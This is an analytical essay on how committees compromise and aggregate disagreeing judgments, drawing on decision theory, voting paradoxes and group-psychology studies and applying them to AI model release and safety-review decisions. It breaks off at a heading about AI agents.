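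The philosopher Frank Jackson described a similar case in 1991. A doctor has a drug that will relieve a patient's skin complaint without curing it. She also has two other drugs, and she knows that one would cure him completely and the other would kill him, but not which is which. If a cure is worth 100 points, relief 90 and death −10,000, choosing between those two at random has an average value of −4,950, compared with 90 for the first drug.

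In these cases, "nobody's first choice" can be a misleading complaint. Suppose one reviewer is 80% sure that the miners are in shaft A and another is 80% sure that they are in B. Each expects two deaths from blocking the shaft they suspect and one from blocking neither, so both should rank the middle option first even though they disagree about the facts. If each is 95% sure, they expect half a death from their own plan, one from blocking neither and 9.5 from the other reviewer's plan. Both should then rank the middle option second, but still well ahead of tossing a coin to choose between their plans. A reviewer should prefer to block a shaft only if they are more than 90% sure that the miners are in it.

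The size of each loss matters as well as the ranking of outcomes. If blocking neither shaft killed six miners, it would still be the second-best option wherever the miners were, but it would have more expected deaths than blocking either shaft. Kolodny and MacFarlane cite Allan Gibbard's diagnosis of this kind of mistake. A driver who speeds through a blind crossing on a country road will very probably do no harm, yet shouldn't do it, because a collision would be so much worse than a short delay. If the only hazard were a mud puddle, the same odds and ranking could justify driving on. A reviewer who reports only that a plan is "probably fine" omits how bad the outcome would be if it weren't, which the executive also needs to know.

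An option that looks moderate may not be safe. Kolodny and MacFarlane add an adviser who knows more about water than the rescuers do and can see that, if they leave both shafts open, the first rush of water will make a clay wall collapse, sealing shaft A and flooding B. Blocking neither shaft would then save everyone or no one, depending on where the miners are, while if the rescuers block A, one miner would die in either case. Blocking A, one of the two options that had looked reckless, is now the cautious choice, and nobody could have discovered this by looking for the midpoint.

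### Giving defenders a head start

The two obvious proposals for an AI model that can find software flaws are to release it to everyone at once or to withhold it. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) compares both with a middle policy of giving the model to defenders first. It treats each flaw as a race between an attacker and a defender. The defender has to find the flaw, write a fix, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. The attacker needs only a working attack, and can sometimes work one out by studying the fix.

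Giving both players a better model speeds up both, so the attacker keeps his advantage. As the shared model improved from GPT-4o to the much more capable Claude Mythos Preview, the calculated frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34, while the defender's welfare hardly changed. Giving Mythos Preview to the defender first, while the attacker still had an older model, reduced the frequency from 0.34 to 0.26 and improved the defender's score from −13.22 to −9.47. Withholding the model from both doesn't give the defender this lead. When Landolt and colleagues varied their uncertain inputs and included the losses from delay, giving the defender a head start was the laboratory's best choice in 80% to 95% of the trials, depending on which models they compared.

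The size of the benefit is much less certain than its direction. Landolt and colleagues could not observe how often each step succeeds, so they took the rates from five simulated experts, all running on a language model. They also assumed that no attacker gets the new model during the head start. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, the value of a head start depends on whether attackers can find a substitute and on how many defenders receive and use the model.

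Still, this middle course works because of who gets the model, not how many people get it. Giving access to a random half of applicants would also be a compromise between everyone and no one, but it would equip attackers as well as defenders.

### The shape of the loss

In the miners case, the middle option has a small loss whichever way the facts turn out. Whether other compromises also do depends on how quickly losses grow as a policy gets further from the right one. Suppose the right level of caution, *t*, is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the company must choose a level *x* before finding out which. The table gives the expected loss for three ways of measuring how bad a mistake is.

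| Choice | Loss = distance squared | Loss = distance | Loss = square root of distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* = 0 or *x* = 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| *x* = 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

At either extreme, the company has an even chance of being exactly right, with no loss, or completely wrong, with a loss of 1, so its expected loss is 0.5. At the midpoint, it is certain to be wrong by 0.5. If the loss is the squared distance, (*x* − *t*)², the midpoint's loss is 0.25, half the expected loss at either extreme. If the loss is the square root of the distance, the midpoint's loss is about 0.71, which is higher than the expected loss at either extreme. If the loss is proportional to distance, the midpoint and the extremes are equally good.

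Losses grow roughly with the square of a mistake's size when small mistakes are nearly harmless and large ones are very harmful. A company that hires slightly too few people to handle reports of misuse will answer some of them late, while one that hires far too few will build up a backlog it never clears. Losses grow roughly with the square root when the first lapse does most of the damage. If a model reveals how to make a weapon, the first leak may matter far more than the next hundred, so a filter half as strict as necessary could be almost as bad as no filter.

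The guarantee about squared error, which favours averaging estimates, therefore applies to policies only if their harm grows in a similar way to squared error. Two reviewers may be wrong to average their safeguards even if they are right to average their estimates of the risk.

Even with squared losses, the exact midpoint is best only when both views are equally likely to be right. Otherwise, it gives the less likely view too much weight. If there is an 80% chance that the right level is 1 and a 20% chance that it is 0, the expected loss is 0.25 at the midpoint, 0.20 at 1, and 0.16 at the best choice, 0.8.

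### Steps that a company can reverse

The company may also learn something from a small release, an advantage that a table of immediate harms leaves out. Suppose a new model has an 80% chance of being safe and a 20% chance of being dangerous. A full release gains 20 points if the model is safe and loses 100 if it is dangerous, so its expected value is 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 100 = −4. Holding the model back is worth 0. The company could also run a trial that would lose 5 points if the model is dangerous and none if it is safe, and then decide whether to go ahead with a full release.

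| Policy | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Release to everyone at once | −4 |
| Hold back | 0 |
| Trial that always reveals the danger | 15 |
| Trial that reveals the danger half the time | 5 |
| Trial that reveals nothing | −1 |
| Trial that always reveals the danger, but too late to withdraw the model | −4 |

A trial that always reveals the danger causes 1 point of expected harm and lets the company collect the full 16 points of expected benefit. A trial that reveals nothing causes the same expected harm and leaves the company where it began, with no reason to release the model. If users have already copied the model by the time the company learns that it is dangerous, the trial is no better than a full release. Holding the model back causes less expected harm than any trial, so the case for a trial depends on the benefits of an eventual release.

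Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, derives a similar condition for businesses deciding whether to adopt AI. In his model, a pilot is better than waiting exactly when the expected value of the abilities it builds exceeds its cost. Greater uncertainty about future technology makes both waiting and piloting more attractive, because the business can walk away if things turn out badly. Tewari is an investor writing about profit, so his figures have little bearing on safety. But he also warns that the advice to "start small" is incomplete unless what people learn on a small scale carries over to a large one, and that warning does apply to safety. For example, a trial with a hundred vetted engineers may show that a model is reliable but reveal almost nothing about what criminals would do with it.

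A company can also learn some things only by waiting. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) distinguish learning by doing, which comes from using a technology more widely, from learning by waiting. Some side effects appear only after enough time has passed, however many people use the technology. In their model, nobody can reduce its use once it has spread, so expanding slowly preserves the option to stop if evidence of harm emerges. They show that a regulator who doesn't know what a firm knows or wants gets the best worst-case result by capping how fast the firm may expand and adjusting the cap as evidence comes in. This is a middle policy between a ban and no restrictions, but it differs from a fixed delay, which ends on the same day regardless of what anyone has learned.

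A company that runs a model on its own computers can reverse a release more easily than Koh and Sanguanmoo assume. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 soon after launching them. It then restored both, with a new filter for Fable 5 that blocks the jailbreak that led to the suspension in over 99% of cases (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). But withdrawing a model can't undo an attack already carried out, and a company may be reluctant to withdraw one that many paying customers rely on.

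### A test for middle policies

An executive can check a proposed compromise with a table like the one for the miners. It should have a row for each original proposal, the compromise and any mixed package that might result if one part of the compromise fails. It should have a column for the case in which each reviewer is right. Reviewers should estimate the harm in each cell directly, as though someone had proposed that policy from the start. Averaging the harms of the two original proposals would assume that the compromise's harm falls between them, which is what the table is meant to check.

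If the compromise is worse than both proposals in every column, the company should choose one of the proposals or look for a third option. If the compromise's losses are tolerable in every column, while each proposal has a terrible loss in at least one, the compromise resembles blocking neither shaft, and only a very confident reviewer has grounds to reject it. In less clear cases, the reviewers have to multiply each loss by the probability they assign to its column and compare the totals.

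Before relying on the table, reviewers should find out whether each safeguard still works at the reduced level and who would have to act for it to work. If the case for the compromise is that the company will learn from it, they should write down which result would make the company stop and whether it could still stop by the time that result arrived. A dispute about one date, such as when to shut down the Davis-Besse nuclear reactor for inspection, may need only a few rows. A plan with many dependent parts, such as the Bay of Pigs invasion, needs a new row each time someone removes a part.

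## How can a committee vote adopt a policy that no member supports?

A committee that decides each part of a policy separately can adopt a package that nobody proposed, even if no member wants to compromise. Suppose three reviewers must decide whether to drop three precautions from a release plan: a delay for more testing, a limit on who may use the model, and human review of requests that an automatic filter flags as suspicious. Reviewer A thinks an early public release is safe as long as people review the flagged requests. Reviewer B would drop the human review if only trusted users had access. Reviewer C thinks the extra testing would make the other two precautions unnecessary.

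| Relaxation | A | B | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release this month | Yes | Yes | No | Passes 2–1 |
| Open to all users | Yes | No | Yes | Passes 2–1 |
| No human review of flagged traffic | No | Yes | Yes | Passes 2–1 |
| All three together | No | No | No | Would fail 0–3 |

The committee therefore releases the model to everyone this month, with nobody reviewing the flagged traffic. All three reviewers would have voted against this package. Like other mixed packages, it may be riskier than anything they had in mind. Reviewer A voted to open the model to everyone assuming that human review would stay, but the ballot didn't allow A to make the vote conditional on that.

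The reviewers may avoid this if they vote in sequence and know the earlier results. Once the committee has dropped the delay and the user limit, B and C can see that human review is the only precaution left, and they will probably vote to keep it. The result is then A's favourite package, but only because human review came last on the agenda. Voting on whole packages would remove this effect of the agenda's order, though the ballot would be longer.

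### Voting on one condition at a time

In *The paradox of multiple elections*, Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour (1998) showed that when people vote yes or no on three conditions, the winning package can be the one that the fewest people voted for. An earlier draft by Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker explains which package wins. Each package gains a point for every condition on which a ballot agrees with it and loses a point for every condition on which they differ. The package that wins condition by condition always has the highest total. In the release example, dropping all three precautions scores 3, one point from each reviewer. Each reviewer's favourite package scores only 1, because that reviewer gives it 3 points and the other two each take away 1. So a reviewer who agrees with two-thirds of a package counts as a mild supporter, even if the remaining third makes it intolerable.

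The result can also be the opposite of the most popular package. Suppose eleven people vote separately on whether to drop each of four precautions. Three want to keep all four. The other eight each want to keep just one, with two people choosing each precaution. The committee votes six to five to drop each precaution, so it drops all four. Nobody wanted that package, and more people wanted to keep everything than wanted any other package. *A strong paradox of multiple elections* (Scarsini, 1998) showed that even the packages closest to the winner may receive no votes.

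If nobody abstains, a committee that votes on only two conditions can't adopt a policy that no member supports. Any two majorities of the same committee share at least one member, and that member voted for both winning positions. Three majorities may have no member in common unless each is larger than two-thirds. In that case, fewer than a third of the members oppose each position, so the opponents can't add up to the whole committee and someone must support all three. For *K* conditions, each majority must be larger than 1 − 1/*K*, as Nehring (2005) notes in *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*. A committee voting on ten conditions would need more than 90% support for each one to guarantee that even one member supports the whole package.

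A better-known rule guards against a paradox named after the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which most voters are on the losing side of most issues, but it offers less protection than it may seem to. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombes Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (2025) gives an example in which two of five people vote yes on all three issues, and each of the others votes yes on a different one. Every issue passes by three votes to two, but three of the five people lose on two of the three issues. According to *The Price of Majority Support* (2022), this can't happen if the average majority is at least three-quarters. But suppose four reviewers vote on whether to relax four precautions, and each objects to relaxing a different one. Every proposal passes by three votes to one, which meets the three-quarters threshold, and everyone wins on three of the four votes. All four reviewers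 may still reject the result because each regards the precaution they lost as essential.

It is harder to establish how often this happens. Brams and colleagues examined the ballots of about 1.8 million Los Angeles County voters on 28 California propositions in November 1990 and found none that matched the county's result on all 28. This is not very surprising, since there are over 268 million ways to answer yes or no to 28 questions. Three environmental bond issues on the same ballot are more informative. Voters approved two and rejected one, but fewer than 6% of them had chosen that combination, which ranked fifth of the eight possible. About 26% had voted for all three and 25% against all three.

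In 1993, the US House of Representatives passed both President Clinton's budget and the North American Free Trade Agreement, although only 18% of members voted for both. In the 1980 federal elections, the winning combination of parties for president, Senate and House was the fourth most popular of the eight possible, treating each district as a voter. In 1976, however, the winning combination was also the most popular. Brams and colleagues also paired the presidency with each house of Congress separately for the five presidential elections from 1976 to 1992. The winning pair was the most popular in eight of these ten cases and the second most popular in the other two.

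These figures show that unpopular combinations sometimes win. They don't show how often everyone would have rejected the winner, because a ballot records only a voter's first choice, not what else they would accept. Many members of Congress who voted for only one of the two bills may have preferred passing both to passing neither. AI companies don't normally publish how their reviewers voted on each condition, so there is no comparable count for releases.

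### Voting on the reasons for a decision

The same problem can arise when reviewers vote on facts instead of conditions. Suppose a company's safety case, its structured argument that a model is safe to release, has two premises: the filters stop known attacks, and monitoring would catch new attacks in time. All the reviewers agree that the model is safe to release if and only if both premises are true.

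| | Filters work | Monitoring works | Safe to release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer B | No | Yes | No |
| Reviewer C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each reviewer's views are consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager noticed this problem in courts. In their example, three judges must decide whether a contract was valid and whether the defendant broke it. The verdict depends on whether they vote on those two questions or directly on liability. Legal writers call this the doctrinal paradox. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) calls it the discursive dilemma, because it can arise in any group that tries to give reasons for its decisions.

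With three premises, a majority can accept each one even though every member rejects the conclusion. List and Pettit imagine three employees who consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Each would make the sacrifice only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee doubts a different claim, so every claim wins two to one while all three oppose the sacrifice.

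List and Pettit proved that other rules share this problem with majority voting. They considered rules that combine individual judgments on connected statements into group judgments. They required a rule to work for every combination of consistent individual views, give each person equal weight, and treat all statements alike, so that the group's verdict on a statement depends only on who accepts it. No rule that meets all three requirements can guarantee a complete set of group judgments (for each statement, the group accepts either it or its negation) that is free of contradictions and includes everything that follows from the accepted statements.

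The votes in the table prove this for three people. Two accept the first premise, two accept the second, and two accept that the premises are not both true. Since these three statements have equal support, the group must accept them all or reject them all. If it accepts them all, it contradicts itself. Rejecting them all is also inconsistent, because completeness then requires the group to accept that both premises are true, even though it has rejected each one. The proof extends to larger odd-numbered groups if we add pairs of people, one who accepts both premises and one who rejects both, since this keeps the support equal. In an even-numbered group, an even split on the conclusion is enough to prove it.

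A committee has to give up one of the requirements to escape the dilemma. If it votes on the premises and accepts whatever follows, it releases the model. If it votes only on the conclusion, it holds the model back, but it may struggle to explain why, since a majority thinks the filters work and a majority thinks the monitoring does. It could also keep the majority's conclusion and drop one of the premises. List and Pettit point out that no statement is inherently a premise. A reviewer who has just seen a serious incident may be surer that the model is unsafe than of any claim about filters, and may infer that one of the premises is false.

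Voting on the premises and voting on the conclusion tend to produce different errors. When every premise is necessary for safety, anyone who accepts the conclusion must accept all the premises, so a majority for the conclusion is also a majority for each premise. A committee that votes on premises will therefore approve every release it would have approved by voting on the conclusion, and some others. Suppose three reviewers judge three premises, each with an 80% chance of being right on any one premise, and their errors are independent. The chance of approving the release is then as follows.

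| | Vote on premises | Vote on conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| All three premises are true | 72% | 52% |
| Exactly one premise is false | 8% | 4% |

Voting on premises makes better use of what the reviewers know when the model is safe, but it nearly doubles the chance of approving a model with one fatal weakness. The comparison assumes that the reviewers are equally good at judging everything. If only one of them understands monitoring, the other two can outvote the person likely to spot the weakness.

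A committee can also avoid the dilemma if its members can be arranged in a row so that, for every statement, those who accept it are all on one side and those who reject it are all on the other. With an odd number of members, the majority's judgments then match the middle member's, so they are as consistent as that member's are. But reviewers who have each found a different weakness can't be arranged this way.

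Another way to avoid the dilemma is to give one executive the final say, as OpenAI and Anthropic largely do. This works if the executive forms a single view of the whole case. If the executive instead sides with most reviewers on each premise, the dilemma returns even without a vote. A committee could also require a large majority for every statement, but List and Pettit warn that a group that can act only when its members largely agree may be unable to act at all.

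The large majorities that protect a simple safety case are not enough for a more complicated one. Suppose a model must pass at least three of four tests. Nehring proved that every reasonable rule for settling the tests separately will sometimes overturn a unanimous judgment about the outcome, unless one person decides everything. He argues that this is a serious objection when members are deciding about their own interests, but not when they share responsibility for a decision, as judges do. Safety reviewers are more like judges, because most of the people at risk are not on the committee. So their unanimous opposition to a release doesn't settle the question on principle, but it is a good reason to re-examine the premises that passed by one vote.

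### Averaging probabilities and benefits separately

A committee that uses numbers can also overturn its members' unanimous view. Suppose launching a model costs 2 units, and two reviewers disagree about both the chance of a benefit and its size. D thinks the model will probably fail but would be very valuable if it worked. E thinks it will almost certainly work but do little good. To be fair to both, a manager averages their figures.

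| | Chance of benefit | Size of benefit | Expected value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer D | 0.1 | 10 | −1.0 |
| Reviewer E | 0.9 | 1 | −1.1 |
| Calculated from the average chance and benefit | 0.5 | 5.5 | +0.75 |

Both reviewers would cancel the launch, but their averaged estimates support launching. Multiplying the average chance by the average benefit brings in combinations that neither reviewer proposed, as with meeting halfway on exposure and safeguards. Most of the expected benefit here comes from combining E's estimate of the chance with D's estimate of the benefit, and neither reviewer believes both.

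The decision theorist Howard Raiffa gave the classic example in 1968, in which a panel of experts advises a neutral decision maker. Metschl's *Agents in Discord. On Preference Aggregation under Uncertainty* presents a modified version in which Alice and Bob must choose between options x and y, whose value depends on which of two situations they are in. Alice gives the first situation a probability of 0.2, and Bob gives it 0.7.

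| | x, first situation | x, second situation | y, first situation | y, second situation | Expected value of x | Expected value of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 10 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Bob | 2 | 9 | 9 | 2 | 4.1 | 6.9 |
| Averages | 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 6.0 | 4.45 |

Alice and Bob both prefer y, but anyone who works from their average probabilities and average values will choose x.

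Replacing the simple average with a more sophisticated formula doesn't solve the problem. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) proved this in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*. They assumed that the group's probabilities depend only on its members' probabilities, and the group's values only on its members' values. They also required the group to adopt any probability on which all its members agree, and never to choose an option when everyone prefers another. A procedure can always meet these conditions only if it adopts a single member's probabilities as the group's. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) extends this kind of result to people whose preferences don't fit the standard model of expected value.

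The manager could average the reviewers' final scores instead. The average of −1 and −1.1 is −1.05, so the company cancels the launch. If the reviewers' scales are comparable, this method never overturns a unanimous preference. But there may be no single probability and benefit that would produce all the group's choices, so those choices may be inconsistent from one decision to the next.

Dietrich (2021) instead shows in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* that a group can choose by expected value and revise its beliefs by Bayes' rule if it takes the ordinary average of its members' values and the geometric average of their probabilities, which in effect means averaging the logarithms of their odds. For D and E, whose odds are 1 to 9 and 9 to 1, the geometric method also gives a probability of 0.5, so the group would still launch against the wishes of both.

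### When people agree for opposite reasons

So far we have taken the launch to be a mistake because both reviewers oppose it. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin disputed that kind of inference. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, Mongin (2015) imagines a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some expect a flood of foreign goods and customs, which they hope will sweep away a way of life they consider backward. The others treasure that way of life and expect the bridge only to make life a little more convenient. Mongin thinks their agreement gives an outside organisation no reason either to build the bridge or not to build it, so the organisation has to decide whose reasons are better.

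Metschl describes a similar case from the economists Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler, in which two gentlemen agree to fight a duel because each is 90% sure of winning. They can't both be right, so their agreement rests on at least one mistake. Later, Mongin (2008) likewise attributed the impossibility results about logically connected judgments to the demand that a group always respect unanimity.

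D and E also agree for opposite reasons. The value of the launch depends on whose chance and whose benefit are right.

| | D's benefit (10) | E's benefit (1) |
|---|---|---|
| D's chance (0.1) | −1.0 | −1.9 |
| E's chance (0.9) | +7.0 | −1.1 |

If the chance and the benefit are separate factual questions, and each reviewer is equally likely to be right about each one, then all four cells are equally likely. Their average is +0.75, so the manager was right to average the figures separately, and the reviewers' shared opposition was misleading. If instead one reviewer is right about both questions, only −1.0 and −1.1 are possible, and the company should cancel. The manager therefore needs to know whether a reviewer who is right about one question is more likely to be right about the other.

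The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a test that can reveal such cases. Each person keeps their own values but tries out the others' probabilities, and the group counts an agreement as robust only if it still holds with those probabilities. D fails this test, because the launch would be worth +7 to D with E's probability. Alice and Bob would both switch from y to x if they adopted each other's probabilities. Metschl observes that people who are convinced the others are wrong may see no reason to let this test overrule them. An executive can still use it to find out which disagreement to investigate first.

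Mongin's argument is weaker when applied to the three reviewers who voted to drop one precaution at a time. They may all believe that any one precaution would be enough, and differ only over which is cheapest to keep. They would then share a reason to reject a release with no precautions, and the committee should respect that rejection. But if A thinks that only human review works and B thinks that only the user limit does, their reasons conflict, and their shared rejection is weaker evidence against such a release.

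Even people who agree about the probabilities can all be wrong. Mongin describes an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball in private and put it back, and an observer asks them whether the number of white balls drawn is even (zero or two). Anyone who has drawn a white ball will think it is probably the only one drawn, and will say that an even number is unlikely. If both people say so, the observer can infer that both drew white balls, so the number is certainly even. Two red teams that have each found half of an attack could agree that the model is safe when their combined findings show that it isn't. They can avoid this by telling each other what they found before anyone counts their opinions.

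### Checkerboard bargains

A package can also mix opposing positions because the two sides knowingly agreed to it. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to some bargains of this kind in *Law's Empire* (1986). He used the term "checkerboard" for laws that settle a dispute about principle by an arbitrary division. For example, a legislature split over abortion might permit it for women born in odd-numbered years and forbid it for those born in even-numbered ones. Each side gets half of what it wants and might prefer this to losing completely. Dworkin thought that most people would still reject the law, and he explained their reaction by a value he called integrity, which requires a state to act on one coherent set of principles. Westmoreland rejects Dworkin's claim that only integrity condemns such unequal treatment, because one may simply think it unjust to treat two women differently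 because of the year they were born.

Suppose a company's reviewers disagree about identity checks, so the company checks only customers with even account numbers. This is unfair to the customers who are checked, and it is poor security because an attacker can keep opening accounts until one gets an odd number. Checking only customers who want help with cybersecurity also divides them into two groups, but for a reason related to the risk. Even an arbitrary division may be justified for a short time as an experiment to find out whether the checks work.

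The best defence of checkerboard bargains is that they can prevent a total defeat. A red team that expects to lose the whole argument may reasonably prefer checks on half of the accounts to none, if checking half has some effect. Bargains across several issues can work better, because each side can give way on what matters less to it. Metschl cites Levi's example of a Catholic and a communist who both think that a national health insurance plan that prohibits abortion is better than no plan. Their motives have little in common, but each has considered the whole plan and accepted it, unlike the reviewers who voted on one precaution at a time.

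Mongin would still deny that their agreement proves the plan is good. But unlike the duellists, who could not both be right about who will win, the Catholic and the communist could both be right about what the plan will do. A similar trade between reviewers is easier to defend when they agree about the risks and differ over how much loss of privacy or delay to accept in order to reduce them. If they disagree about whether a filter works, a trade does not answer that question.

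## Do disagreeing groups really settle in the middle?

When two people with different estimates must agree on one number, they usually settle about halfway, even when one of them is clearly the better judge. But in larger groups where most members already lean the same way, discussion tends to push them further in that direction, past their initial average. So whether a safety committee splits the difference depends on how its members' opinions are spread at the start, and on whether anyone can show the others who is right.

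### Equal say for unequal partners

Sella, Blakey and colleagues (2018), in *Who Gains More*, paired 60 maths or humanities students and asked each to mark where a number belonged on a line from −1,000 to 1,000. The partners then saw both marks and took turns moving a slider until neither wanted to change it. They could talk, they knew what the other person studied, and they could generally tell which of them was better at the task, but they still settled on roughly the average of their two marks. The joint answer was more accurate than the better partner's only when the two had similar skill and were both fairly accurate. Afterwards, the weaker partners said they were only slightly worse, and the stronger partners also thought the gap was small.

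Psychologists call this habit equality bias. Medical Xpress' *Assumptions of equality lead to poorer group decisions* (2015) describes a larger test by Mahmoodi and colleagues, in which 98 men from Denmark, Iran and China worked in pairs. On each of 256 rounds, both men said which of two brief displays had contained a faint target. When they disagreed, one of them, picked at random, decided for both. The better partner was correct about 70% of the time, so he had reason to give way at most 30% of the time, but he did so more than 40% of the time. The weaker partner gave way about half the time, far less often than he should have.

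This habit makes the pair's decisions worse. If the pair always went with the better partner, it would get 70% of its disagreements right. When he is wrong, the other man must be right. So if the better partner gives way 40% of the time without knowing when he is wrong, the pair gets 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54% of its disagreements right, barely better than tossing a coin.

The bias persisted when the researchers showed the men how well each was doing, when they secretly made the task harder for the weaker partner, and when they paid for correct answers. It was about the same in all three countries. Bahador Bahrami, the senior researcher, suggested that people may share a decision to share the blame, or to avoid making a partner feel left out. *Making better decisions in groups* adds that members of small groups tend to match each other's displays of confidence, which hides differences in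 ability. A biologist on a safety committee who politely tones down her certainty may be hiding the only sign that her colleagues should defer to her.

### When two heads are worse than one

*Optimally interacting minds*, an earlier study by Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010), shows how unequal partners have to be before working together does harm. It used a similar visual task but let the partners discuss their disagreements. Among 15 pairs of similar ability, joint decisions beat the better partner's own. In a second experiment, the researchers secretly blurred the task for one partner on some rounds. The benefit then disappeared, and most of the very unequal pairs did worse than their better member alone.

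The researchers' explanation is that partners tell each other how confident they are, but not exactly what they saw or how reliable their eyesight is. Call the partners' sensitivities *s*₁ and *s*₂, where a higher figure means that someone can detect a fainter target. If they share only their confidence, the best sensitivity they can reach together is

(*s*₁ + *s*₂) / √2

This is higher than the better partner's sensitivity only if the weaker partner's is more than about 41% (√2 − 1) of the better partner's. With sensitivities of 1 and 0.8, the pair reaches 1.27. With 1 and 0.2, it reaches only 0.85, so the better partner should work alone. If the partners could instead pool what they had seen, weighted by its reliability, they would reach √(*s*₁² + *s*₂²), which is 1.28 in the first case and 1.02 in the second, and a weak partner would never make the pair worse than the better partner alone.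 This gives reviewers a reason to exchange transcripts and test logs as well as verdicts and levels of confidence.

In two further experiments, Bahrami and colleagues found that pairs gained nothing if they could exchange only their choices, but did gain from talking even if they never learned the right answers. The second result is mildly encouraging for safety reviewers, who may wait years to learn whether they were right. But people have an immediate sense of how clearly they saw something, and it is much less obvious that they have an equally trustworthy sense of how likely a rare disaster is.

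*Social influence protects collective decision making from equality bias* reports that pairs gave too much weight to the weaker partner when each person first made a private decision. Pairs that had done badly this way improved when they negotiated a joint answer from the start. A company should collect its reviewers' estimates before they talk if it wants to know how much independent evidence it has, but doing so may turn the later discussion into a negotiation between two declared positions.

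People who can decide alone move less toward the other person's view. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which combines 129 datasets, found that people move on average 39% of the way from their own estimate to an adviser's, and that information about the adviser's quality influences them most. Even so, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, found that 89 people working with seven artificial advisers gave their own judgment too much weight, even when told exactly how accurate they and each adviser were. The resulting loss was especially severe with the better advisers. An executive at OpenAI or Anthropic who already has a view on a release is in much the same position and may stop well short of the midpoint, whereas two reviewers who have to sign the same recommendation would probably meet there.

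### Arbitrators and juries

Labour arbitrators have a reputation for splitting the difference. When a union and an employer can't agree on a pay rise, the arbitrator often awards something close to the midpoint of their offers. The economist Henry Farber pointed out in 1981 that this is weak evidence that arbitrators compromise, because the offers may depend on the expected award. Suppose both sides expect the arbitrator to consider 4% fair. The union asks for 6% and the employer offers 2%, each leaving the same room to concede. The arbitrator could award 4% without looking at the offers and still seem to have split the difference.

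To tell the two explanations apart, researchers have to vary the offers while keeping the facts of the dispute the same. Farber and Max Bazerman did this by giving practising arbitrators hypothetical cases. The arbitrators responded to both the facts and the offers, and paid less attention to the offers when they were far apart. But in David Bloom's statistical models, published in 1986, awards fell mechanically between the two final offers, and the facts seemed to make little difference. The models left a great deal of variation unexplained, so Bloom's result describes arbitration on average, not what any particular arbitrator does.

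Either way, people who expect a split have a reason to exaggerate. A red team that needs three months for testing, and expects the launch team to offer none, will do well to ask for six. A three-month delay would then look like a compromise even though the red team got everything it wanted. (Some arbitration systems discourage this by making the arbitrator choose one of the two offers unchanged.)

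Jurors sometimes compromise on a question that has no legitimate midpoint. Suppose half of a jury thinks a company caused an injury and owes $1 million, while the other half thinks it did nothing wrong and owes nothing. They agree to find the company liable and award $400,000, an amount that no juror believes is right. American courts call this a compromise verdict and don't allow it, because jurors aren't supposed to reduce damages to reflect their doubts about liability. A judge who suspects one may order a new trial. It is hard to know how common these verdicts are, because juries deliberate in secret and the judge usually has to infer the bargain from an award that is too small for the injury and evidence that could have supported either side. Outsiders who see only a company's final release plan also have difficulty telling whether it was a compromise.

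### When discussion makes a group more extreme

In 1961, James Stoner asked people to advise imaginary characters who had to choose between a safe option and a riskier but more rewarding one. Each participant named the lowest chance of success at which the risk would be worth taking. The participants then discussed the same cases in groups and agreed on an answer for each. The groups accepted worse odds than their members had accepted on average beforehand, which surprised people who thought of committees as cautious. Later researchers found other cases in which discussion made groups more careful.

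Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni found a more general pattern in 1969. French students who already rather liked President de Gaulle liked him more after discussing him, and those who had a somewhat poor opinion of Americans came to think worse of them. Psychologists call this group polarization. The name is slightly misleading, because the members move together rather than apart, further in the direction they already favoured. Furnham, in *Group polarisation and risky decisions*, concludes from the research that group decisions are usually more extreme than the average of the members' initial views.

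Groups can also move away from the middle when they choose a number. Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (2000), in *Deliberating about Dollars*, studied about 3,000 people in six-person mock juries deciding how severely to punish companies for harming someone. When jurors rated severity on a scale, deliberation raised high ratings and lowered low ones, as polarization would predict. When they set an amount in dollars, deliberation pushed awards up. In 27% of cases, the jury awarded at least as much as its harshest member had wanted before the discussion.

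The researchers attribute the increase to a "rhetorical asymmetry", meaning that arguments for a larger award are more persuasive than arguments for a smaller one. A juror who wants to punish a careless company can point to the victim's suffering and the size of the company's profits, while a juror who wants a lower figure may seem to be making excuses for the company. Discussion also made awards vary more from one jury to the next. Safety reviewers may face a similar asymmetry, but it could favor either more or less caution. It is hard to argue against another safeguard when a colleague has just described a pandemic, or for another month's delay when everyone else in the company has been preparing for a launch.

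Polarization seems to have two main causes. Members who lean the same way mostly hear new arguments for the view they already hold, and they may also want to appear at least as committed to it as their colleagues. Both causes weaken when a group contains two opposed camps. In 1978, Amiram Vinokur and Eugene Burnstein formed groups of six from two equal factions with opposite views, and the factions moved towards each other after discussion.

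Suppose four reviewers rate a release from −5 (block it) to +5 (approve it at once). If they start at 1, 2, 3 and 4, their average is 2.5, and discussion may well raise it to 3 or more. If they start at −4, −3, 3 and 4, they are more likely to split the difference and end near zero. The first group may therefore approve a release more enthusiastically than its members would have separately, without noticing that they disagreed.

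### AI agents that dilute their expert

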